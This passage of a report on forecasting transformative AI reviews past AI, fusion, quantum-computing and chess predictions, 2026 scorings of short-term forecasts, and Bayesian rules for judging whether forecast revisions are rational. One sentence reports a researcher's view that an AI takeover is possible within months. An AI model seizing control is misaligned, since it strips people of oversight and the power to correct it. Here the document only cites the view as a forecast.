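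In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a claim often made by people who dismiss AI forecasts, that AI has been twenty years away for as long as anyone has worked on it. Of the 257 predictions about AI they collected, going back to 1950, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, so the claim has some truth to it, but most fell outside that range.

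Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that forecasters choose a date just within their own lifetimes, so that they can hope to benefit. They compared predicted dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. Another of their findings, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was wrong. Katja Grace later traced it to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

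Even if everyone had said "twenty years", that wouldn't prove they were refusing to learn. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the median wait stays the same. The 95 dates also came mostly from different people, who made their predictions public because they had something to say about AI. To show that forecasters keep postponing AI, you would need repeated forecasts from the same people, or at least from people chosen in the same way.

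A 1972 poll also counts against the idea that experts always said twenty years. The British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when computers would match an adult human's intelligence. Nearly all expected it to take at least twenty years, and many said fifty years or more, which meant no earlier than 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Who was right about the last eighteen months?

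Short-term forecasts of AI progress can be scored against what happened. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, scored forecasts for the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the leaders of AI companies had predicted faster progress than occurred, and not by much. What they expected in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen.

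| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

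Todd's own forecasts of the two test scores were higher than most, and still far too low.

Todd's main claim holds up on these measures, but some details need correcting. He writes that most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute collected those forecasts between April 20 and May 11, and the medians were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On May 8, METR estimated the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had made most of the progress expected for the year almost immediately, which supports Todd's point, but in May it had not yet passed either median.

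The same survey doesn't fit his ranking of the forecasters. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters' date for AGI was also three years earlier than the experts'. If superforecasters were the slowest group in 2025, they were no longer slower than the experts on these questions by the spring of 2026.

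Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2050. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, so the date didn't move earlier even as AI improved. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that appears to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

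Todd's heading for this part is that almost nobody predicted it. That is true of the date, but some experts had already taken the possibility seriously. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about AI solving a Millennium Prize problem or substantially helping to solve one. They gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, or roughly 9% by the end of 2027. Todd had given 7% by that date. The timing surprised the experts, but they hadn't ruled out an early success, even though the 2054 figure might suggest they had.

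The misses in the table are also less independent than they look, because one wrong guess about the pace of AI progress could have produced several of them. Todd explains that in early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He often forecast something halfway between the fast and slow trends, and progress followed the fast one. Forecasters did better where they expected little change. Todd and most others correctly predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

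Accuracy over a year or two may not tell us which forecasters to trust about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected it by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the small advantage of those who expected it later could easily have been chance. People who agree on next year's benchmark scores can still give different arrival dates because they disagree about how much AI with those scores will change AI research or the economy.

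Company leaders did much worse on another list. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled predictions as a success, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code. But the site selects the "loudest" predictions and grades each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic. With only five cases, the score doesn't give much support to either view.

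### Ten years from a working ITER

Fusion is the usual example of a technology whose predicted arrival keeps getting later. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion power plant exists. One failed prediction proves little, but the schedule for ITER, an experimental reactor that 33 countries are building in southern France, provides a series of forecasts. The first milestone was "first plasma", when the machine would be switched on for the first time. The next was running on deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would use.

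| Date of schedule | First operation | Wait | Deuterium–tritium operation | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | 2027 | 17 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | 2035 | 19 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years | 2039 | 15 years |

Between 2006 and 2024, the planned date for ITER's first operation moved eighteen years later, so the start was as far away in 2024 as it had been in 2006. This comparison slightly overstates the delay, because in the last schedule ITER's managers replaced first plasma with a more ambitious start using a more complete machine. The fuel milestone has also slipped by almost a year per year.

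A constant hazard is a poor explanation for ITER's steady wait, although it would produce the same pattern. ITER is a building project that needs known parts, and its managers should learn each year how long the remaining ones will take. They also had reasons to publish hopeful dates, since the member governments had to keep paying. The official dates assumed that nothing would go wrong, so a forecaster who noticed that each schedule slipped should have added a delay to the next one.

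Earlier fusion plans depended explicitly on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published five possible paths to a demonstration power plant. With the most generous funding, the plant would operate in 1990. With more moderate increases it would operate in 2005, and with level funding the planners expected no plant at all. The government later spent less than even the slowest path to a plant required. Critics who say the planners promised fusion by 1990 leave out the funding condition. If we count effort instead of years, fusion researchers had far fewer chances to succeed than the number of years suggests.

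Fusion has also passed some milestones. The US National Ignition Facility planned that by 2012 it would get more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers put in, and it did so in December 2022. That experiment was still very far from a power plant, so whether fusion has "arrived" depends on the threshold, as it does for AI.

### Codebreaking and chess

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani have surveyed specialists every year since 2019 for the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report*, published with the Global Risk Institute. They ask how likely a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within a day is to exist in 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 years. The specialists choose from ranges of probability, so the report gives their average answer as a low and a high figure.

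| Survey | Specialists | Average chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 17–31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19–34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28–49% |

This is a rolling-window probability, so it would have stayed level under a constant hazard. The midpoint rose from 24% to about 38% in two years, mostly in the second. Some of the increase may come from changes in the panel, which lost nearly a third of its members. But there was also new evidence in 2025, when the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits, down from the 20 million he and Martin Ekerå had estimated in 2019. Nobody had built a machine of either size. As with Cotra's forecast, better algorithms brought the date closer by reducing the hardware needed, a change that someone watching only the hardware would have missed.

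In computer chess, the technology did arrive after decades of disappointment. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. By then Simon and Newell's prediction was a standard example of AI hype. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the original deadline.

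All that time, programs had been improving fairly steadily on the rating scale used for human players. The MIT program Mac Hack reached a rating of roughly 1,400 in 1967, and a program called Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983, a rise of 53 points a year. Someone who extended that trend in 1983 would have forecast that a computer would reach 2,800, around the level of Kasparov at his best, in 1993, which was four years too early. The corrected version of Laplace's rule, which uses only the 26 years since the prediction, gives 2009, twelve years too late.

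The chess example makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Chess has an unusually good measure of progress, with a clear level at which the computer wins, and we remember it partly because the trend continued. But it shows that progress can be steady even while forecasters miss deadline after deadline. In 1983, the ratings were much better evidence about when computers would win than the missed deadlines, which were evidence about Simon and Newell's judgment.

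### What reviews of old forecasts can support

These series cover only a handful of technologies. Several people have tried to assess how accurate long-range forecasts are in general, with very different results.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel grade the list, and the panel judged fewer than half of the predictions to be good and on time, though about 80% of those on computers and communications were. That higher rate may just reflect how quickly computing improved in those decades, which tended to make bold predictions about it come true, so it may not mean that AI forecasts will do as well.

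A forecast's grade can depend as much on who grades it as on who made it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his optimistic forecasts, graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and rated 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong graded a similar set and rated only a little over 40% true or weakly true. Many of the predictions were about how common or important a device would be, and graders can read such words strictly or generously.

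Luke Muehlhauser's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for Open Philanthropy, reviews studies of forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. He found very few studies good enough to show how far to trust long-range forecasts today. Most old forecasts were too vague to grade. Few came with probabilities, so a reader usually can't tell whether a forecaster who was wrong had been 55% sure or 95% sure. Graders also rarely had a simple rival forecast for comparison, so they usually couldn't tell whether a 50% success rate was impressive because the predictions were surprising or poor because anyone could have made them.

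Some of the better data come from psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and 1997 collected experts' probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He and his colleagues later scored them. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can help over 25 years on some subjects, though it's hard to know in advance whether AI is one of them.

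There are fewer resolved cases than the number of forecasts suggests. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, but high-level machine intelligence will arrive only once, if at all. If it arrives in 2030, most of those researchers will have predicted it too late, but their shared error will count as only one surprise. For this reason, Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

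People repeat some forecasts more than others, which makes the overall record look worse, or sometimes better, than it is. Bhabha's two-decade forecast and Simon's ten-year forecast are repeated because they were wrong in an interesting way. People rarely repeat forecasts that were roughly right, or those of cautious experts who declined to name a date. Enthusiasts have their own list of sceptics who called something impossible shortly before it happened. Even if every example is accurate, neither list shows how often forecasters are wrong.

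### How far dates usually move

The table compares the series that give a date.

| Forecast | Period | Date moved from | To | Change per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (AI researchers) | 2016–2022 | 2061 | 2060 | 0.2 years earlier |
| High-level machine intelligence (AI researchers) | 2022–2023 | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| AGI (Metaculus) | About 2020–2025 | About 2070 | About 2030 | 8 years earlier |
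| Transformative AI (Cotra) | 2020–2022 | Early 2050s | About 2040 | About 6 years earlier |
| First operation of ITER | 2006–2024 | 2016 | 2034 | 1 year later |
| Deuterium–tritium operation of ITER | 2010–2024 | 2027 | 2039 | 0.9 years later |

The absence of transformative AI would, by itself, have moved these AI dates slightly later. In the forecast that spread an 80% chance over forty years, each year without transformative AI moved the median half a year later. The AI forecasts mostly moved earlier, and by more than ten times as much, so other evidence, or changes in who was answering, must explain nearly all of the movement.

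The revisions also came in bursts. From 2016 to 2023 the researchers' date moved earlier by an average of two years per calendar year, but almost all of the shift happened in the last year. Another burst followed in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. In 2025 Patel had given even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job like a person. Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

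Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from the fact that forecasts from surveys, prediction sites and models based on computing have all moved earlier. This agreement is some evidence, since the methods could have diverged, but it is weaker than agreement among independent forecasts would be, because the forecasters read each other's work and reacted to the same releases. ITER's schedules also all moved in one direction, but only because the planners kept making the same kind of mistake.

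Forecast dates in these cases show no general tendency to move later or earlier. ITER's dates moved later at every revision, while the main AI dates barely changed in the researchers' surveys before about 2020 and have moved earlier since. A forecaster whose median for AI moved five years during 2026 would be well within the range of past revisions. One who still gave the same date as in 2020 would be unusual, and would need to explain why the evidence that led other forecasters to revise their dates should not have mattered.

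## Checking whether a series of revisions is reasonable

If a forecaster says 60% one year and 50% the next, a reader can check whether the two numbers are consistent with each other, even without knowing enough about AI to judge either one. This is possible because a rational forecaster's revisions follow certain rules whatever the evidence was.

### Today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's

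A forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If that average were higher, she would already have a reason to raise today's probability.

The invented forecast from the start of the report gave a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, including 10% for 2027. At the end of 2027, the 60% will become 100% if transformative AI has arrived and 55.6% if it hasn't and there is no other news:

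10% × 100% + 90% × 55.6% = 60%

If p is the probability of arrival by a deadline and h is the chance of arrival in the coming year, a year without arrival lowers p by h(1 − p)/(1 − h). Here that is 4.4 percentage points, which anyone with the forecast could have calculated before the year began. If the forecaster reports 60% again, or drops to 40%, she needs a reason other than the year having passed without arrival.

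Real years bring other news, so 55.6% is an average over all the ways 2027 could end without transformative AI. Suppose rapid and slow progress are equally likely in such a year. If rapid progress would raise the forecast to 65%, slow progress has to lower it to about 46%. A forecaster can therefore check a forecast by listing the news that would change it. If all of that news would move the forecast in the same direction, today's number is wrong.

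The rule allows a rational forecast to drift in a predictable direction, as long as a likely small change in one direction balances an unlikely large change in the other. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, an online essay from 2022, shows how the expected drift depends on the question. While nothing happens, the probability falls for an event that could occur any time before a deadline, but should stay level for an event with a fixed date, such as a candidate winning an election. The probability that one event will come before another, such as transformative AI before a treaty banning it, can drift either way.

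A forecast of catastrophe can even be likely to rise. Suppose transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 8%. If it arrives, the risk rises to 10% before anyone knows the outcome, so the forecaster should expect to become more worried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point in 2023, but he also showed that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 2% today should think it at most 20% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%. Carlsmith had watched people become much more worried each time a better model came out. If they could foresee the better models, they should have been more worried already.

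The rule applies only when both forecasts are about the same event, so a reader should convert rolling-window probabilities into fixed-date ones before comparing them.

### How much a forecast should move

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the averaging rule into a test of whether someone changes their mind too much or too little. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. No uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, so the expected movement over the whole forecast equals the initial uncertainty.

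The proof is short. If a forecast goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). The average value of q is p, so this difference is zero on average.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within five years. She lowers her forecast by ten points after each quiet year, reaching 0% after the fifth, and raises it to 100% if the event happens. To be coherent, she must give the event a 1 in 6 chance of happening in the first year, because a 1 in 6 chance that her forecast rises 50 points balances a 5 in 6 chance that it falls 10. The chances for the next four years must be 1 in 7, 1 in 8, 1 in 9 and 1 in 10, each assuming the event hasn't happened by the start of that year.

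| When the event happens | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 5 × 0.1² = 0.05 |
| Year 1 | 16.7% | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Year 2 | 11.9% | 0.1² + 0.6² = 0.37 |
| Year 3 | 8.9% | 2 × 0.1² + 0.7² = 0.51 |
| Year 4 | 6.9% | 3 × 0.1² + 0.8² = 0.67 |
| Year 5 | 5.6% | 4 × 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.85 |

The paths on which the event happens have an average movement of 0.45. They make up half the total probability, and the quiet path makes up the other half:

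50% × 0.05 + 50% × 0.45 = 0.25

This equals the starting uncertainty, 50% × 50%, as it should. But only the path where the event happens in the first year has a movement of exactly 0.25. A critic who saw only the quiet path would find a fifth of the expected movement and might accuse the forecaster of ignoring evidence. If the event happened in year 5, the same critic would find more than three times the expected movement and might call her erratic, even though she followed the same rational policy in both cases.

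Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single series of forecasts moves too little to have come from a rational forecaster. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 0% in fifty one-point steps has a total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, of only 0.005. So a forecast of AI arrival that has drifted down gradually for years can't, by itself, show that its author is stubborn. Too much movement is easier to detect. A rational forecast that starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07, and someone who swung between 30% and 70% thirteen times would exceed that.

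To test a forecaster properly, a reader needs many forecasts with known outcomes. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb, which takes about twelve questions that start at 50%, or 33 that start at 10%. The arrival of transformative AI is only one question, so the reader has to use the forecaster's shorter-term predictions on topics such as benchmarks and revenue. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the forecasts are right, since someone can reason coherently from false premises.

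The test also needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that almost any series of expected values could come from a rational person if we don't know how uncertain they were. The test therefore can't show that a forecaster who gave only dates, such as 2060 and then 2047, revised unreasonably.

They tried it on 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half too, which suggests a lasting habit. Careless reporting can produce the same pattern, and *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noise can make even a rational agent seem to overreact. But reporting errors would explain the whole 20% only if they were typically about 13 percentage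 points when a volunteer's true belief was 50%, which seems too large. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much.

Thomas Kwa applied similar arithmetic to AI in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A forecast that starts at 50% and moves one point at a time needs about 2,500 steps to reach certainty (0.25/0.01²), which is four or five a week if the answer becomes clear over ten years. One reply gave a counterexample in which a 50% chance of doom is spread evenly over ten years and there are no warning signs. The forecast then typically moves by only about a tenth of a point a week until doom arrives. Kwa and his critic agreed that both patterns can be rational and that nobody should aim for a set number of changes. AI in 2026 was much closer to Kwa's case because strong evidence kept arriving. A forecaster who revised only because time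 had passed probably overlooked some of that evidence.

### The size of good revisions

The best evidence on how accurate forecasters revise comes from a four-year forecasting tournament. In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 participants who made forecasts on 481 geopolitical questions. The most accurate participants made frequent, small changes. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed it by 11 points. People who often re-entered their old forecast unchanged were slightly less accurate.

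The people who made small changes did well mostly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction, so their success doesn't show that everyone should make smaller changes. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the scores with every change cut by 30%, accuracy got worse. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved it very slightly. Half the questions ran for less than three months, so these results may not apply to forecasts that run for decades.

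The recalculated scores suggest that people reacted too little, while the movement test, applied to the same tournament, suggests that they moved too much. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) offers a possible explanation for both results. In experiments and in betting and financial markets, people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will overreact to a quiet year and underreact to a surprising measurement.

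Experts can underreact badly to strong evidence. Collins, summarising Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised "foxes", who draw on many ideas, they changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, changed theirs by 19% of the required amount, and in some exercises moved in the wrong direction. In the earlier comparison between Kokotajlo's forecast for TED-AI and a sceptic's, TED-AI arriving by the end of 2028 should raise the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast from 50% to 84%. A typical fox would raise it only to 70%, and a typical hedgehog to 56%.

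### Signs of a bad revision

| Failure | How it shows | What would excuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival stays the same distance away | The median moves a year later every year, and the forecaster gives no reason | A constant hazard, with fixed-date probabilities that fall as they should |
| The threshold changes | The old and new forecasts describe different events | The forecaster also gives a new forecast for the old threshold |
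| The forecaster abandons a view when its headline year passes | Its weight falls much further than the likelihood ratio allows | Other strong evidence from the same year |
| Every outcome was "expected" | Neither fast nor slow progress ever counts against the view | A prediction written down beforehand |

Changing the threshold can be an improvement if the old one was vague or no longer matters. But the forecaster should revise the forecast under the old threshold before switching, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the new threshold.

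People who abandon a view too quickly often believe they are being rigorous. In the same comparison, if transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the weight on Kokotajlo's forecast should fall only to 43%. A fall to 5% would be justified only if the forecast had given arrival by then a 95% chance, rather than 27%. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, says all-or-nothing thinking leads a theory's supporters to argue away a contrary observation because they believe it could destroy the theory. They could instead become a little less confident and wait for more evidence.

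Forecasters can also err by explaining away a failed forecast. Tetlock catalogued the excuses experts made for theirs, and CXO Advisory lists three: the timing was off, it was a close call, or they had bad luck. Each of these is sometimes true. If 2028 passes without TED-AI, "off on timing" is a fair defence of Kokotajlo's forecast, because he had put 73% on later dates or never. It would be a poor defence for someone who had given 2028 a 90% chance. Readers can judge whether the excuse is fair only if the forecaster recorded the probabilities in advance.

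### A written revision schedule

A forecaster can prevent most of these failures by writing down three things.

A forecaster should begin by stating her full probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive, including the probability that it never does. She should also state what threshold AI must meet to count as transformative, who will judge whether it has, and how likely she thinks catastrophe would be for each arrival date. She should also say whether her forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

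Next, she should calculate what the forecast will be after one, three and five years without arrival if she learns nothing else. Here is a schedule for the invented forecast, assuming that each year from 2032 to 2041 has a 2% chance of arrival, that the conditional risk is always 20%, and that any catastrophe happens in the year of arrival.

| | End of 2026 | After one year | After three years | After five years |
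|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival by the end of 2036 | 70% | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Arrival in the next year | 10% | 20% | 17% | 5% |
| Median arrival | End of 2030 | Mid-2031 | End of 2036 | End of 2041 |
| Catastrophe by the end of 2036 | 14% | 13% | 10% | 5% |

The forecaster can also use the schedule to check her original forecast. This schedule implies that five years without arrival would move the median to a date eleven years later. If she finds that absurd, her distribution doesn't match what she believes, and she should correct it before the years pass.

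A reader who knows only the 70% forecast can construct a rough schedule by assuming a constant hazard, as *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction* explains. The chance of no arrival by the end of 2036 starts at 30% and rises to 0.3^f if transformative AI still hasn't arrived when a fraction f of the ten years remains. The probability of arrival by that date is then 66% after one year, 57% after three and 45% after five. The one-year figure is almost the same as in the table, but the five-year figure is nearly twice as high, so the forecaster should publish the whole distribution.

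Finally, she should log changes due to other evidence separately from those due to the passage of time. Suppose that at the end of 2027 she puts the chance of arrival by 2036 at 75%. She would log a fall from 70% to 67% for the year that passed and a rise from 67% to 75% for, say, a new measurement of how much AI speeds up research. That rise moves the odds from 2:1 to 3:1, so she is treating the measurement as 1.5 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. A critic can then dispute that ratio rather than whether she has changed her mind too much.

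*Adjusting probabilities for the passage of time, using Squiggle* suggests having software lower each probability on schedule and alert the forecaster when relevant news appears. She would still have to judge the news herself. If her revisions for evidence other than the passage of time raise the forecast year after year, she may be reacting too slowly each time, and should ask whether she could have foreseen the next rise.

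Rival forecasters can also agree in advance on how much each possible result should change their minds. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes that opposing schools of experts stake their reputations on bets of this kind, with scorecards to hold them to the terms. For AI, Kokotajlo and a sceptic could each publish a schedule and the likelihood ratios they would accept for the next year's main measurements, so that neither could later claim to have expected whatever happened.
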